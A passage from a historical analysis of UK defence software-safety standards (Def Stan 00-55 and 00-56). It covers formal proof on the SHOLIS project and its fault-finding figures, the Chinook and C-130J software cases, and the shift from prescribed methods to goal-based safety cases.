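A supplier had to choose which obligations justified the extra work of formal proof. On the centrifuge, only *Unlock* and *Start* could leave the machine running with its door open, since *Lock* and *Stop* always move it towards safety. A sensible plan would therefore be to prove *Unlock* and *Start* formally and give rigorous arguments for the other two.

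The distinction mattered because people make mistakes in rigorous arguments. If the designers had listed only two modes in the table, a tired reviewer might have missed the omission, but a proof checker would have rejected the proof until somebody dealt with the third. However, a proof checker helps only if one exists for the notation, and this was one of the standard's weak points.

### Code and static analysis

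The program for *unlock* is now very short:

    procedure Unlock
        if mode ≠ spinning then
            mode := ajar

Separate code moves the bolt to match *mode*. The code proof covers each of the program's two paths, as it did for the earlier version, and both match *UnlockC*.

Static analysis comes before any such proof, because it finds simple mistakes cheaply. The draft standard had strict rules against code that can never run, variables that the program never uses, and variables that it reads before giving them a value. Information flow analysis goes further, by working out which inputs can affect each output. According to the design, the new value of *mode* depends on the old one. Suppose a programmer leaves out the test and writes only:

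    mode := ajar

The new mode no longer depends on anything, and the analysis reports a mismatch. But if the programmer writes "=" instead of "≠", the new mode still depends on the old one and static analysis reports no error. The code proof catches this mistake, as it would catch the missing "not" in the earlier program.

The interlock has 5 + 9 + 5 = 19 obligations, counting one code proof for each of the four operations and one for start-up. Most are trivial, and a person could do all of them in an afternoon. A real controller with dozens of variables and operations would have far more, and each change to the specification could require repeating many of them.

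### Testing, audit and the certificate

Three modes and four operations make twelve cases, so the testers can run them all. They also have to test what the proofs did not cover, including the code that moves the bolt, the compiled machine code, and the speed sensor. The standard treated validation, which checks the finished software against its users' needs, separately from these tests.

The standard also had clauses on tools and existing software. A supplier might want to run the interlock on an operating system it had bought elsewhere, with no formal specification. The door's safety would then depend on code that nobody had proved anything about.

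The Ministry of Defence's *The Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991) required the supplier to sign a Safety Critical Software Certificate at the end of development, and gave the certificate its own annex. A supplier would find it harder to excuse signing a false certificate than writing a weak paragraph in a design document. Other clauses applied through production and service, so the standard also covered changes made to the software years later.

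The UK ministry's safety assurance authority, unlike the American evaluation centre, left much of the detailed checking to each project's verification team and auditor. This avoided a central queue, but two auditors could disagree about how rigorous an argument had to be, and they lacked a body of rulings like the one the American centre had built up.

### What critics said the tools could not do

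Unlike the Z example, a real project needed software. Praxis, a British firm that Thomas helped to found, used Z and a similar notation called VDM more heavily than almost anyone. Jones and Thomas write that there were "almost no tools available" for such notations, which limited the firm's ability to run prototypes or carry out proofs. Mike Spivey at Oxford had written a program that checked the types in a Z specification. It would reject *locked = 7*, but it would accept *BadUnlock*, which has no type errors but is still wrong. Z had no international standard until 2002, so different projects could use slightly different versions.

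The shortage of provers for Z was a serious objection to requiring machine-checkable proofs. A supplier with a Z specification and no suitable prover had to either write rigorous arguments by hand or translate the whole specification into a language that some prover accepted. Translation can introduce mistakes, and it was expensive at Sizewell B. Static analysis tools were much better developed, since MALPAS and SPADE had grown out of the ministry's own research. But they worked on program text and could not help a designer discharge proof obligations about a Z specification.

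Teaching staff to read specifications was less of an obstacle than critics might have expected. Praxis taught computer science graduates to read Z in five days, one on discrete mathematics and four on the notation. Learning to write it well took longer and required working on a project with experienced people. But Praxis is a favourable case, because it recruited people who were interested in the methods. On IBM's project, one fairly senior manager said "I hate mathematics" when assured that Z was only mathematical notation.

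Barroca and McDermid found in *Formal Methods Use and Relevance for the Development of Safety* that industry had mostly used formal specification and had proved programs much more rarely. They thought formal methods were valuable in principle and saw some practical evidence for them, but noted that it is hard to tell which factor made a project succeed. For example, a firm that uses the specification language Z may also have better engineers.

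Civil aviation regulators considered the same techniques but declined to require them. In May 1993 Victor Carreno, of NASA's Langley Research Center, answered a mailing-list question about other standards that required formal methods. His reply, *Re* (Carreno, 1993), quoted DO-178B, the guidance for airborne software that American and European bodies had published in December 1992. DO-178B listed formal methods among several alternative methods that an applicant could use, some of which it had left out of its main text because of "inadequate maturity" or limited use in airborne software. It also acknowledged that the most thorough application of formal methods could be equivalent to analysing a system exhaustively.

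Clark told Parliament that Britain had taken the lead in setting out requirements "to meet the needs of the late 1990s". On that view, a standard limited to what the tools of 1991 could do would have been out of date within a few years, and a more demanding one would encourage firms to build better tools. The standard was also labelled "interim", so suppliers could expect revisions.

Geary's main argument was that early analysis would save a project money later. He put the typical cost of correcting a flaw after production at 100 times the cost of correcting it during specification and design. He also argued that 00-56 kept costs down by limiting 00-55 to the components that needed it. He had found that people who applied 00-56 to projects contradicted some of the complaints about its style from people who had only read it.

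These are good arguments for doing hazard analysis and specification early. They are weaker for code proof, which comes after most design decisions and needs the scarcest skills. Geary's evidence from live projects also concerned 00-56, and nobody had yet finished a project under the whole of 00-55.

Clark's answer left a gap between April 1991, when a ministry project manager could first write 00-55 into a contract, and the late 1990s. During that time, a supplier under such a contract would carry the risk that the tools were not ready. Geary reported that contractors found it hard to quote a fixed price even for safety assessments under 00-56, because they had little experience of the work and couldn't predict how much a design would need. Project managers had either limited in advance which hazards would be investigated or divided the work into smaller packages, each with its own price.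 A supplier bidding to prove software correct had even less basis for a price. SHOLIS, a system that advises ships' crews on whether a helicopter can land safely, became the first project to attempt every requirement of 00-55.

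## Defence projects under the UK standard

SHOLIS, the Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System, stores limits for each type of helicopter and each operation, such as take-off or landing. It compares the selected limits with the ship's sensor readings and raises an alarm when conditions go outside them. Wrong advice could destroy an aircraft, so the alarm software was classed as safety integrity level 4, which brought it under Def Stan 00-55.

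Power Magnetics and Electronic Systems developed SHOLIS for the Ministry of Defence, and Praxis wrote the application software as its subcontractor. The project started in 1993. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (2000), by King, Hammond and colleagues, is the main account of it. Three of the four authors worked at Praxis.

### What Praxis proved

Praxis started with over 4,000 requirements in English and wrote a specification of about 300 pages in Z and English. Its engineers then wrote the program in SPARK, adding formal comments called annotations. The Ada compiler ignores the annotations, but the SPARK tools check the program against them. In the SPARK of the time, the centrifuge's unlock operation would look roughly like this:

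    procedure Unlock
    --# global Mode;
    --# derives Mode from Mode;
    --# post (Mode~ = Spinning -> Mode = Spinning) and
    --#      (Mode~ /= Spinning -> Mode = Ajar);
    is
    begin
       if Mode /= Spinning then
          Mode := Ajar;
       end if;
    end Unlock;

The *global* line names the variables the procedure uses, and the *derives* line says which inputs affect each result. The *post* line is the specification, in which Mode~ means the value beforehand. A tool called the Examiner works backwards from the *post* line along each path through the program and produces a formula, called a verification condition, that somebody has to prove. On the path where the machine is stopped, the program sets Mode to Ajar, so the formula is:

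    Mode ≠ Spinning  ⇒  (Mode = Spinning ⇒ Ajar = Spinning)
                        and (Mode ≠ Spinning ⇒ Ajar = Ajar)

This is true, and a second tool, the Simplifier, can prove formulas this easy without help. Engineers prove the harder ones with an interactive proof checker.

SHOLIS had 27,000 lines of Ada declarations and statements, and 74,000 lines of annotations. The Examiner produced about 9,000 verification conditions from them, of which 3,100 concerned whether the program met its specification and kept its safety properties. The other 5,900 concerned errors that would stop the program while it ran. For example, a program might average two readings by calculating (A + B)/2. If the largest number the machine can hold is 32,767 and both readings are 20,000, the average fits but the sum doesn't. The condition for that line requires a proof that the sum always fits.

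The Simplifier proved 6,800 of the 9,000 conditions, or 76 percent. It did better on the run-time errors, where it proved 84 percent, and the rest follows by subtraction:

    run-time conditions proved automatically:    84% of 5,900   ≈ 5,000
    other conditions proved automatically:       6,800 − 5,000  ≈ 1,800 of 3,100  (58%)

So the engineers had to work on about two in five of the conditions that compared the program with its specification.

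SHOLIS took 19 person-years, which at 220 working days a year is about 6.5 lines of Ada a day for the project, including specification, testing and management. In 1987, Young and McHugh had estimated two to six lines a day for verification alone. The comparison somewhat favours SHOLIS, because Praxis proved only the safety-critical code against its specification, but it still suggests that the tools had improved a great deal.

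Critical and non-critical code shared one processor, so Praxis also had to show that the non-critical code could not interfere with the critical code. Praxis used information flow analysis to show that the non-critical code did not corrupt critical data. It also proved the whole program free of run-time errors and argued that every loop would end.

The Z specification needed about 150 more proofs, which covered 500 pages. Most concerned preconditions, like the obligations for *Unlock* in Z. Others concerned safety properties that span several operations, such as the requirement that the crew get the correct warning after the system reads the sensors, compares the readings with the limits and updates the display. Praxis proved both that a warning appears when it should and that it doesn't appear when it shouldn't, because a false alarm could stop a helicopter from landing when it needed to.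 The engineers wrote the Z proofs by hand as rigorous arguments, with some help from tools, but unlike the code proofs, these were not checked by a computer.

Even on SHOLIS, proof did not cover the whole system. A full specification of the scheduler, which combines all the system's functions, would have been at least ten times longer than the 315-line specification of one procedure, so Praxis proved only selected properties of the scheduler, such as the safety invariants. The device drivers had no formal specification, so the engineers wrote *f* for whatever a driver did and recorded the properties they relied on. They also justified a few conditions informally, either because they had no formal description of the hardware or because the code closely mirrored code they had already proved.

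The compiler's optimiser also had a bug, so Praxis switched it off. On another occasion the compiler produced instructions that allocated memory while the program ran, which SPARK is meant to rule out. An engineer who could read the machine code wrote a script to look for such instructions.

### Faults found for the effort

Praxis recorded which phase of the project found each fault and how much effort each phase took. The percentages below are from *Fault Breakdown*, a summary of the project's data. The last column divides faults by effort for the phases meant mainly to find faults.

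| Phase | Faults found (%) | Effort (%) | Faults ÷ effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3.25 | 5 | |
| Z proof | 16 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| High-level design | 1.5 | 2 | |
| Detailed design, code and informal test | 26.25 | 17 | |
| Unit test | 15.75 | 25 | 0.63 |
| Integration test | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Code proof | 5.25 | 4.5 | 1.17 |
| System validation test | 21.5 | 9.5 | 2.26 |
| Acceptance test | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
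| Other, such as management and training | 8 | 32 | |

Unit tests check one piece of the program at a time, while system validation tests check the whole system against its requirements. The project found 330 faults in all, so the figures for proof and unit testing are roughly:

    Z proof:     53 faults ÷   105 days  ≈ 0.5 a day
    code proof:  17 faults ÷   188 days  ≈ 0.09 a day
    unit test:   52 faults ÷ 1,045 days  ≈ 0.05 a day

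Z proof found faults ten times as fast as unit testing, and code proof nearly twice as fast. An earlier paper on the project, King, Hammond and colleagues' *The Value of Verification* (1999), defined faults more broadly and reported slightly different percentages. With those figures, Z proof is still ten times as fast and code proof is a little over twice as fast.

The order of the work favoured Z proof, which was the first verification phase and so had the most faults left to find. Code proof was at a disadvantage because Praxis had done much of the unit testing before most of the code proof began. The team checked a sample of the other faults that unit testing had found and confirmed that code proof would have caught them too.

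Another objection is that the Z proof figure leaves out the effort of writing the Z. Praxis says it would have written the specification anyway. Counting the whole specification phase as part of Z proof lowers its score from 6.4 to 2.1, which is still more than three times the score for unit testing but slightly below that for system validation.

The best evidence for Z proof is a comparison that doesn't depend on the order of phases. While two engineers worked on the proofs, the independent verification team spent similar effort studying the same specification to write test cases. The proofs exposed 50 faults in the specification, and writing the tests exposed four. Both teams had already formally reviewed the specification, so careful reading had missed these faults. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the testers' task was to write tests and any faults they found were a by-product.

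The authors classified 32 of the faults that came from precondition proofs:

| Fault in the specification | Number |
|---|---|
| Contradictory operations, like *BadUnlock* | 11 |
| Missing cases | 7 |
| Wrong behaviour specified | 6 |
| Missing information about what the user had already done | 4 |
| No value given for a variable after the operation | 4 |

In ten of these cases (the wrong behaviour and the missing values), the engineer noticed the fault while working out exactly what the Z specification meant in order to write the proof, not because a proof failed. Weissman had attributed a similar benefit to the reading that Blacker's verifiers did.

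Faults found per day is also only one measure of a method's value. In the mailing-list discussion *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, one participant asked whether efficiency meant finding the most faults for the effort or having the best chance of finding all of them. On SHOLIS, the two measures rank the methods differently. Unit testing was slow, but it found two faults in critical fixed-point calculations, where SPARK's model could not handle rounding. The formal test phases together found about 40 percent of all faults, and the two kinds of proof found 21 percent.

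Nobody has published an analysis of how serious the faults were. Most of those found by code proof were run-time errors that would have occurred only in very unlikely circumstances, but one was significant. In that case, the proof of the safety properties failed because one path through the program broke an invariant. A developer then put the test system into a clearly invalid state by pressing a few buttons.

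SHOLIS can therefore support the claim that proving properties of a specification is an efficient way to find faults in it, at least for a skilled team working on a system of this kind. It is much weaker evidence for the tenfold ratio. "Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?" describes the work as a commercial development, not an experiment, and says that 330 faults are too few to be conclusive. Praxis owned the SPARK tools and sold this kind of work. The engineers who did the proofs had years of experience with formal methods, and the system ran as a single process on one processor. The paper expresses doubt that as much could have been done on a heavily distributed system.

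Ladkin (2016) pointed out in the same mailing-list discussion that circumstances have changed since then. About eight engineers on SHOLIS shared one server, and some proofs took days to run. Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK* reports that computers improved so much within a few years that the entire proof could have run overnight.

The ministry did not review any of the proofs. Praxis's verification team, which was independent of the developers but belonged to the same company, reviewed the code proofs and a sample of the Z proofs. It found only typographical errors in the sample. In 2000 SHOLIS still had to be evaluated before it could go to sea, so the published figures don't show how many faults remained when it entered service.

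### The Chinook Mk 2's engine software

Critics of the ministry often cite the Chinook Mk 2 helicopter as a case where the ministry ignored warnings about safety-critical software. A computer system, FADEC (Full Authority Digital Engine Control), regulated the fuel supply to the helicopter's two engines. Computer Weekly's *The Chinook accident in 1989* describes a test that year, two years before the interim standard, in which one sensor signal was already faulty when the testers disconnected another to simulate damage from gunfire. The software should have held the fuel supply steady, but it took the missing signals to mean that the engines had slowed down, and added fuel. The rotors reached up to 140 percent of their normal speed.

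Def Stan 00-55 could not have been a contract condition for this software, because the standard didn't exist when the suppliers wrote the code. Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010) published a memo of 30 September 1993 from Boscombe Down, the ministry's centre for testing aircraft, which shows what the assessors thought should apply. According to the memo, Boeing's hazard analysis had classed the software as safety-critical, and Boeing recommended writing it to the most demanding level of the civil guidance, DO-178. Boscombe Down also said that static code analysis was its normal way of verifying such software, and had been when the software was specified.

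The ministry's contractor EDS had done this analysis in July 1993. Boscombe Down relied on the results when it warned officials in London against trusting the software, according to Computer Weekly's *EDS report on 'dangerous' Chinook software published for the first time*. Boscombe Down advised a rewrite. Computer Weekly told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the ministry rejected this advice because a rewrite would have disrupted the upgrade programme and senior RAF officers thought the concerns exaggerated. The RAF was also short of Chinooks. Meanwhile, the ministry was taking legal action against the FADEC suppliers, claiming that the software had not been designed to recognised military or civil standards.

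On 2 June 1994 a Chinook Mk 2 crashed on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. The RAF blamed the two pilots, but a review cleared them in 2011. The software analysis predates the crash by almost a year, so it can't show the cause.

The dispute over static code analysis is more relevant here. Computer Weekly's *MoD did not tell the whole truth on Chinook software* reports that the ministry publicly argued that Boscombe Down had been unable to validate the software because the centre used this technique. An anonymous post in an aviation forum, *BOI into the 2012 Tornado Collision over the Moray Firth*, quotes an explanation that the technique was Boscombe Down's own policy and had no support in defence standards. The writer replies that ministry policy required it. The memo partly supports the writer, since it describes the analysis as normal procedure, but a test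 centre's normal procedure doesn't necessarily bind a supplier. If the contract didn't require code that analysts could check in this way, Boscombe Down had little power to insist on it afterwards.

By May 2026 campaigners had obtained more ministry documents under freedom of information law. West Coast Today's *New documents raise doubts about Chinook crash verdict* reports their claim that RAF staff and technical experts had raised concerns about the aircraft. In that report, the ministry offers sympathy to the families and says that legal proceedings limit further comment, but it doesn't discuss the software.

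### The C-130J

Lockheed began formal development of the C-130J Hercules transport aircraft in September 1992, according to *Avionics Modernization and the C-130J Software Factory*. The interim standard was already 17 months old, so the British could have cited it when they ordered the aircraft. But Chapman describes the software as built to DO-178B, because Lockheed wanted both civil and military certification. The RAF, the lead military customer, asked for extra checks, most notably static analysis.

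Lockheed had written about 80 percent of the core software for the aircraft's main computer in SPARK. Before testing, it analysed the software's information flow but did no proof. Chapman reports that Lockheed saved 80 percent of the budget for the most demanding tests that DO-178B requires. Analysts in the UK later did some proof work on the same software. Chapman worked for the company that sold SPARK, and he gives some of the credit to Lockheed's own methods.

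The ministry also commissioned a third party to assess the aircraft's safety-critical software in detail (Granville and Harrison, 1998). Lloyd's Register led the work, with a company called Aerosystems. Daniels, who worked on it at Lloyd's Register in 1995, recalls that the firm used MALPAS to check software in Ada, C and assembler (*Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, 2014). In a later message, Daniels says that they analysed only software at DO-178B's two highest levels, A and B, because analysing all of it would have cost too much (*Thorough Test Suite?*).

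German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, reported that static analysis found no significant difference in anomaly rates between level A and level B software. Level A requires much more thorough testing, so German, who worked for the British defence research company QinetiQ, took this as evidence against relying on tests. Daniels says the article describes the C-130J project and calls the analysis flawed because a tight schedule forced the analysts to examine the code before anyone had tested it. If that is right, the extra testing at level A couldn't have affected the figures. Chapman, who also worked on the aircraft, asked whether this was true of all the code or only the parts Daniels had seen.

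German's figures for cost help to show what the ministry was buying. He put the average cost of analysing an aircraft's safety-critical software after the fact at under $13 million, for about 500,000 lines. The most rigorous technique, which compares code with a mathematical specification, proceeded at about five lines per person per day:

    500,000 lines ÷ 5 lines a day       = 100,000 person-days
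    $13 million ÷ 100,000 person-days   = $130 a day

Nobody could hire a skilled analyst for $130 a day, so most of the code must have received cheaper kinds of analysis, which don't show that a program meets its specification.

### How often the ministry enforced the standard

SHOLIS is the only project known to have been completed under the full requirements of the 1991 standard, including proof. Its developers said in 1999 that they believed it was the first. Whether it met the requirements in full depends on how strictly we read them, because it used informal justifications and had a small amount of code outside SPARK.

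Elsewhere the ministry seems to have treated proof as optional. German wrote in 2003, after a later issue had replaced the interim standard, that Def Stan 00-55 was "normally recommended" for defence projects. He described two approaches under the standard, formal methods during development and static analysis of the code, and said that formal methods had not been widely adopted. Some aircraft then entering service had begun development in the late 1970s, when the tools were poor and the standard didn't yet exist. Newer projects had short schedules and bought many ready-made components built to civil rules that didn't require formal methods.

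These explanations fit the Chinook and the C-130J, but they don't explain what happened on new British projects with software written specially for the ministry, where 00-55 should have been easiest to enforce. The ministry does not appear to have published a list of contracts that cited the standard, the waivers that project managers granted, or the safety certificates that suppliers signed. Without these records, we can't tell how many contracts besides SHOLIS required full proof.

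Failed projects are particularly hard to count. Chapman describes one at safety integrity level 4 but does not name the customer or the standard. Its engineers generated ordinary Ada from design diagrams and planned to convert the code to SPARK after testing, to satisfy the regulator. They reported rapid progress at first, but the generated code broke SPARK's rules and was badly organised for analysis, so they had to change it late in the project. The finished system did not meet its requirements, and its scope was under review when Chapman wrote.

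## How the UK requirement was relaxed, 1997 to 2021

Most defence projects of the 1990s went ahead without full proof, but the Ministry of Defence took longer to change its written rule. Until December 2004, contracts for new equipment could cite a standard that made formal methods compulsory. No later issue of the standard has restored that requirement.

The ministry moved its software requirements back and forth between Def Stan 00-55, which covered software alone, and Def Stan 00-56, which covers the safety of whole systems.

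| Standard | Date | Scope | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00-55, interim Issue 1 | 5 April 1991 | Safety-critical software (SIL 4) | Required |
| 00-55, Issue 2 | 1 August 1997 | All safety-related software | Formal specification required at SIL 3 and 4 |
| 00-56, interim Issue 3 | 17 December 2004 | Whole systems | Left to the supplier |
| 00-56, Issue 4 | 1 June 2007 | Whole systems | Left to the supplier |
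| 00-55, interim Issue 3 | 12 December 2014 | Programmable elements | Left to the supplier |
| 00-55, Issue 4 | 29 April 2016 | Programmable elements | Left to the supplier and the standard it adopts |
| 00-55, Issue 5 | 28 July 2021 | Programmable elements | Left to the supplier and the standard it adopts |

A programmable element is software, or hardware that engineers configure much as they would write a program.

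### Did the 1997 issue soften the mandate?

In 1997 the Ministry of Defence extended the standard from safety-critical software, the scope of the 1991 interim version, to all safety-related software in defence equipment. The 1997 issue was therefore not a retreat on formal specification, although people often describe it as one.

Clause 26 of the new issue, "Selection of Methods", set out the techniques a supplier had to use. Escher Technologies, which sells proof tools, summarises them as formal methods of specification and design, structured design methods, static analysis and dynamic testing (running the program and checking the results). The supplier could leave some of these out at lower safety integrity levels (SILs) if it justified doing so. But Escher writes that "formal specification is mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4", and so is semantic analysis at SIL 4.

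Suppose the designers of the centrifuge add a mechanical latch, and the hazard analysts lower the bolt software from level 4 to level 3. Under the 1991 interim standard, the supplier would no longer need a formal specification, unless the contract also applied the standard to less critical software. The 1997 issue would still require one. The 1997 issue's permission to omit techniques applied mainly to software that the 1991 rule hadn't covered.

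It is harder to tell whether the ministry softened the requirement for proof. In 1991 a supplier had to support its proof obligations with at least a rigorous argument. In Escher's summary of the 1997 issue, the compulsory technique closest to a code proof is semantic analysis, which examines what a program computes. Two tool companies disagreed about what semantic analysis involved.

Escher offered a tool that proves mathematically that each procedure meets its specification. LDRA, which sells testing tools, instead offered "Exact Semantic Analysis", which runs the program along many paths and checks annotations in the code as it goes. In its leaflet *Testing safety-critical software for the Def Stan 00-55 standard*, LDRA justifies this approach by claiming that any static investigation "must be at best approximate".

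For a real controller, which has too many inputs to test exhaustively, an auditor who accepted LDRA's reading would have asked for much less than the interim standard did.

The 1997 issue was demanding in other respects. According to the LDRA leaflet, it had clauses on object code verification, which checks the instructions the compiler produced. The Orange Book had placed that work beyond class A1. The 1997 issue also kept the independent safety auditor and had a clause on a software safety case. The retreat that people remember was mostly in enforcement, since by 2003 an analyst at QinetiQ described the standard as "normally recommended".

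### A safety case in place of prescribed methods

The large change came with Issue 3 of the companion standard, Def Stan 00-56, on 17 December 2004. The Ministry of Defence published Issue 4, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, in 2007. According to its revision note, the ministry updated the text for clarity and removed the "interim" label, so the approach itself dates from 2004.

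Under clause 9.1, the contractor had to produce a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Clause 11.3.1 required "compelling evidence that safety requirements have been met". The amount and quality of the evidence depended on the risk, the system's complexity and how unfamiliar the circumstances were. The mandatory volume doesn't mention formal specification, proof or static analysis.

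A supplier could still offer a proof as evidence, but even a complete proof wouldn't have been enough on its own. Clause 11.3.2 required diverse evidence, so that an error in one piece would not undermine the whole argument. A supplier with a proof of *unlock* would also have needed other evidence, such as a test on a real machine.

Escher tells customers that under Issue 4 analytical evidence should provide the primary argument, and that the guidance recommends rigorous analysis, automated where possible. But the guidance was in a separate volume that suppliers did not have to follow. The mandatory volume called only for objective evidence "where possible" and didn't rank analysis above testing.

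Tenderers had to submit a compliance matrix, a table showing which clauses they would meet and explaining any they would not. A supplier who skipped formal specification at SIL 3 was breaking a clause in 1997, but there was no such clause in 2007, so the omission would not appear in the matrix.

The ministry explained the purpose of the 2007 text by citing British employers' legal duty to reduce risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable. Risks reach that level when the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The ministry counts lost military capability as part of that cost. A fixed list of methods fits this test badly because whether a method is worth its cost varies from system to system.

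The ministry also wanted arguments about whole systems, including people and procedures, which both earlier issues of 00-55 had left outside their scope.

Some professionals also doubted rules that prescribe a process. In *Issues in the Application of Software Safety Standards*, Squair (2005) discussed 00-55, 00-56 and several civil and military standards, and considered whether such rules address the real causes of software accidents.

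### Suppliers without guidance

A supplier that had to argue its software was safe still needed to know what argument the ministry would accept. Jolliffe writes that people expected 00-56 to provide guidance on safety-related software once 00-55 had gone, but that this guidance "proved elusive" despite several attempts.

*An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, describes Issue 4 as stating what a supplier must achieve without stating how. This let each project judge its software in context, but project teams lacked clear guidance for doing so. The ministry's Chinook Mark 3 team had difficulty determining whether the helicopter's engine control and cockpit display software were safe.

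The ministry commissioned York's Software Systems Engineering Initiative to fill the gap, and the group finished the first issue of its Standard of Best Practice in August 2009. It asks for four things in a software safety argument. On the centrifuge they would look like this:

| Part of the argument | Centrifuge example |
|---|---|
| The requirements are valid | "Running" means that the drum is turning |
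| The software satisfies them | The program never opens the bolt while *mode* = spinning |
| Each requirement is traceable | The hazard "door opens while the drum is turning" leads to the formula, the design and the code |
| The software is of good quality | No division by zero or similar error, and proper control of versions |

Formal verification is strong evidence for the second part and helps with some of the fourth. It can't establish the first.

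The York guidance also calls missing confidence an "assurance deficit". A supplier can justify a deficit by showing that the cost of removing it would be out of proportion to the benefit. So a supplier without a code proof could argue that one wasn't worth the money, and the project's managers would decide whether to accept the argument. If they rejected it and nobody could find an affordable remedy, the guidance allowed them to end the project.

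Escher reports that other suppliers commonly turned to civil standards such as IEC 61508 and DO-178C, and that where no comparable civilian application existed, they often used the 1997 issue of 00-55, which the ministry had already replaced.

### When 00-55 lapsed

Sources give different dates and labels for the end of the 1997 issue of 00-55, mostly because they describe different events. A commercial catalogue entry marks it as superseded on 17 December 2004, the day Issue 3 of 00-56 came out. Jolliffe says the Ministry of Defence declared it obsolete on 29 April 2005. A September 2007 note in the catalogue entry calls it "obsolescent", because the ministry no longer required it for new equipment but kept it for maintaining equipment already in service.

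These dates are consistent if 00-56 replaced 00-55 for new work in December 2004 and the ministry formally announced 00-55's status in April 2005. "Obsolescent" is the better label for the years that followed, because a firm repairing software on an existing ship could still have been working to 00-55 in 2007, although a firm bidding for a new ship was not. The catalogue now lists the ministry's separate 1997 guidance volume as withdrawn.

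*Interim Def Stan 00-55 Issue 3* (Parsons, 2014) announced a seminar on the reissued text in June of that year, but the catalogues date the text's publication to 12 December, so the seminar was probably about a draft. Some catalogues also date the 1991, 1997 and 2016 issues to 1 January, which looks like a placeholder used when only the year was recorded.

### The standard comes back without the mandate

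Jolliffe writes that the ministry reissued 00-55 because it needed clarity and consistency when it bought safety-related software, and because the old standard was still one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. Parsons's notice adds that people often blamed software for failures in large government and industry projects, and describes the ministry as "resurrecting" the standard.

The ministry revived the number 00-55 and the separate treatment of software, but it dropped the compulsory methods. The scope of each reissue starts with a result the supplier must reach, "achieving, assuring and managing the Design Integrity" of programmable elements.

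The new standard, Issue 3 of 00-55, did go beyond the civil rules by requiring assurance against security failures that could affect safety, such as a cyber attack on an aircraft. *MAA/Def Stan 00-970 NPA/2015-002* (2015), a Military Aviation Authority proposal to amend the airworthiness rules, pointed out that the civil guidance for airborne software and hardware did not explicitly cover security. It also proposed removing 00-56 Issue 4 as the source of the software requirement, now that 00-55 was available again.

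Issue 4, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2016), devoted a clause to selecting and agreeing standards and an annex to adopting an open one. The 2021 version, now in force, states the policy as "civil standards where possible and military standards only as necessary". The preferred way to comply is to follow recognised good practice through "an adopted PE Open Standard, with proven pedigree". A contractor who wants to do something else must propose and justify it.

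For the centrifuge, a contractor would work through Issue 5 roughly as follows:

1. It assesses how the programmable parts could fail and contribute to a hazard. This requires information about the whole machine, so the contractor has to get it from the firm that assembles the system or record its assumptions and try to validate them.
2. The software that displays the remaining time can't credibly contribute to a hazard. If the ministry agrees, the contractor need do nothing more about it.
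3. For the bolt software, the contractor adopts a civil standard and the ministry agrees to the choice.
4. If the machine will go on a warship, the civil standard may not deal with shock, vibration or attack. The contractor identifies the shortfall, which the standard calls the "Military Delta", and adds further measures.

Whether the bolt software gets a formal specification now depends on the civil standard and on what the contractor and the ministry agree. DO-178B, for example, treated formal methods as one alternative among several. A ministry team can still ask for a proof in a contract, but Issue 5 doesn't require one at any level of risk.

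The ministry still uses Issue 5. The Defence Safety Authority has built on it in *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), a code of practice for munitions and explosives with sections on agreeing the open standard, agreeing the depth of the evidence and having the programmable elements independently evaluated.

### Goal-based and prescriptive standards

Safety engineers call 00-56 Issue 4 a goal-based standard because it specifies the result and lets the supplier choose how to reach it. A prescriptive standard, like the 1997 issue of 00-55, specifies the methods.

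The best argument for goal-based rules is that they allow methods that nobody had thought of, or nobody trusted, when the rules were written. The 1989 draft of 00-55 would have banned distributed processing, but a goal-based rule lets a supplier build a distributed system and argue that it is safe. The 2021 issue was meant to be "technology agnostic" for the same reason, though its drafters conceded that this was unlikely ever to be fully achieved. Goal-based rules also let suppliers reuse evidence from civil certification, which matters to a ministry that buys many ready-made components.

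Prescribing a method can also leave more room for interpretation than it seems to. The 1997 issue named semantic analysis as a method, and one company responded with a prover and another with a test tool. Someone still had to decide whether the supplier's work was good enough.

But a prescriptive clause makes some omissions easy to spot, because an auditor can simply ask to see the formal specification. Under a goal-based standard, the supplier writes the argument, chooses the evidence and has a commercial interest in getting the argument accepted. The ministry then has to find any weaknesses, which requires staff with enough expertise.

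On SHOLIS, the Z proofs exposed 50 faults that formal reviews had missed. Under Issue 4, a supplier could have stopped after the reviews and submitted the records as evidence. This weak argument could have been accepted, because it would have looked respectable and nobody would have known about the faults.

The York researchers tried to guard against this by requiring suppliers to search for counter-evidence and assess how it affects the argument. Their guidance also gives managers safety arguments from similar projects for comparison. This helps only if those arguments were good, since the next supplier just has to match them. The guidance says that experts can judge the technical evidence but that the final decision may be a matter for management. Managers are also responsible for the budget and the delivery date.

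Menon and colleagues report that the team struggled to reach any conclusion about the Chinook Mark 3, not that it accepted a bad argument. A standard without agreed criteria can therefore delay a system as well as let a poor one through. The researchers had reason to stress the difficulty, because they were explaining why their own guidance was needed, but Jolliffe's account of the missing guidance supports them.

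On balance, the goal-based approach suits the ministry's purchases better, because so many of the products it buys were already built to other organisations' rules. But it did not serve the purpose that had made 00-55 distinctive, which was to get suppliers to do mathematics they would not otherwise have done. Suppliers who already believed in proof could use it under either standard, but the rest had a reason to learn it only while the clause was compulsory and enforced.

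The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), Issue 8 of 00-56, tightened the wording by changing "should" to "shall" in every requirement that used it, "to avoid commercial ambiguity". A contractor who works to a different standard must also show that its safety management requirements are equivalent and produce equivalent evidence.

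## Why the two mandates did not spread verification

By 2005 neither defence department required firms starting new work to prove anything about their software, and few firms chose to. In the United States, verification had stopped spreading long before the rule lapsed. MacKenzie and Pottinger found that design proof was no more common in the mid-1990s than in the mid-1980s, and that the code proof people had expected to follow never came.

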